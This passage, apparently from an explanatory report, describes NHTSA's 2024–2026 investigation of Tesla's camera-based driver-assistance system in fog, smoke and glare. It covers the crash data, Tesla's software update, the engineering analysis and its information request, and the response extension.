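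Tesla began work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The sample is small and the estimate is the company's own, but it suggests that the update fixed the monitor for some conditions but not others.

The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because the number of miles driven in fog or glare isn't public and NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The crashes also don't show that the cameras alone caused each one, since a driver was supposed to be watching. NHTSA is partly concerned that the drivers may not have known they needed to take over.

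In March, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which NHTSA (2026) estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. This step could provide the basis for a recall, according to Transport Topics. In July, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). It asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, a breakdown much like the cells of the runway table. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise a problem and alert the driver. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during each second of delay.

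NHTSA also asks in its letter which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list the ones its engineers have found, but tests can't establish that the list is complete.

Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. By early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.
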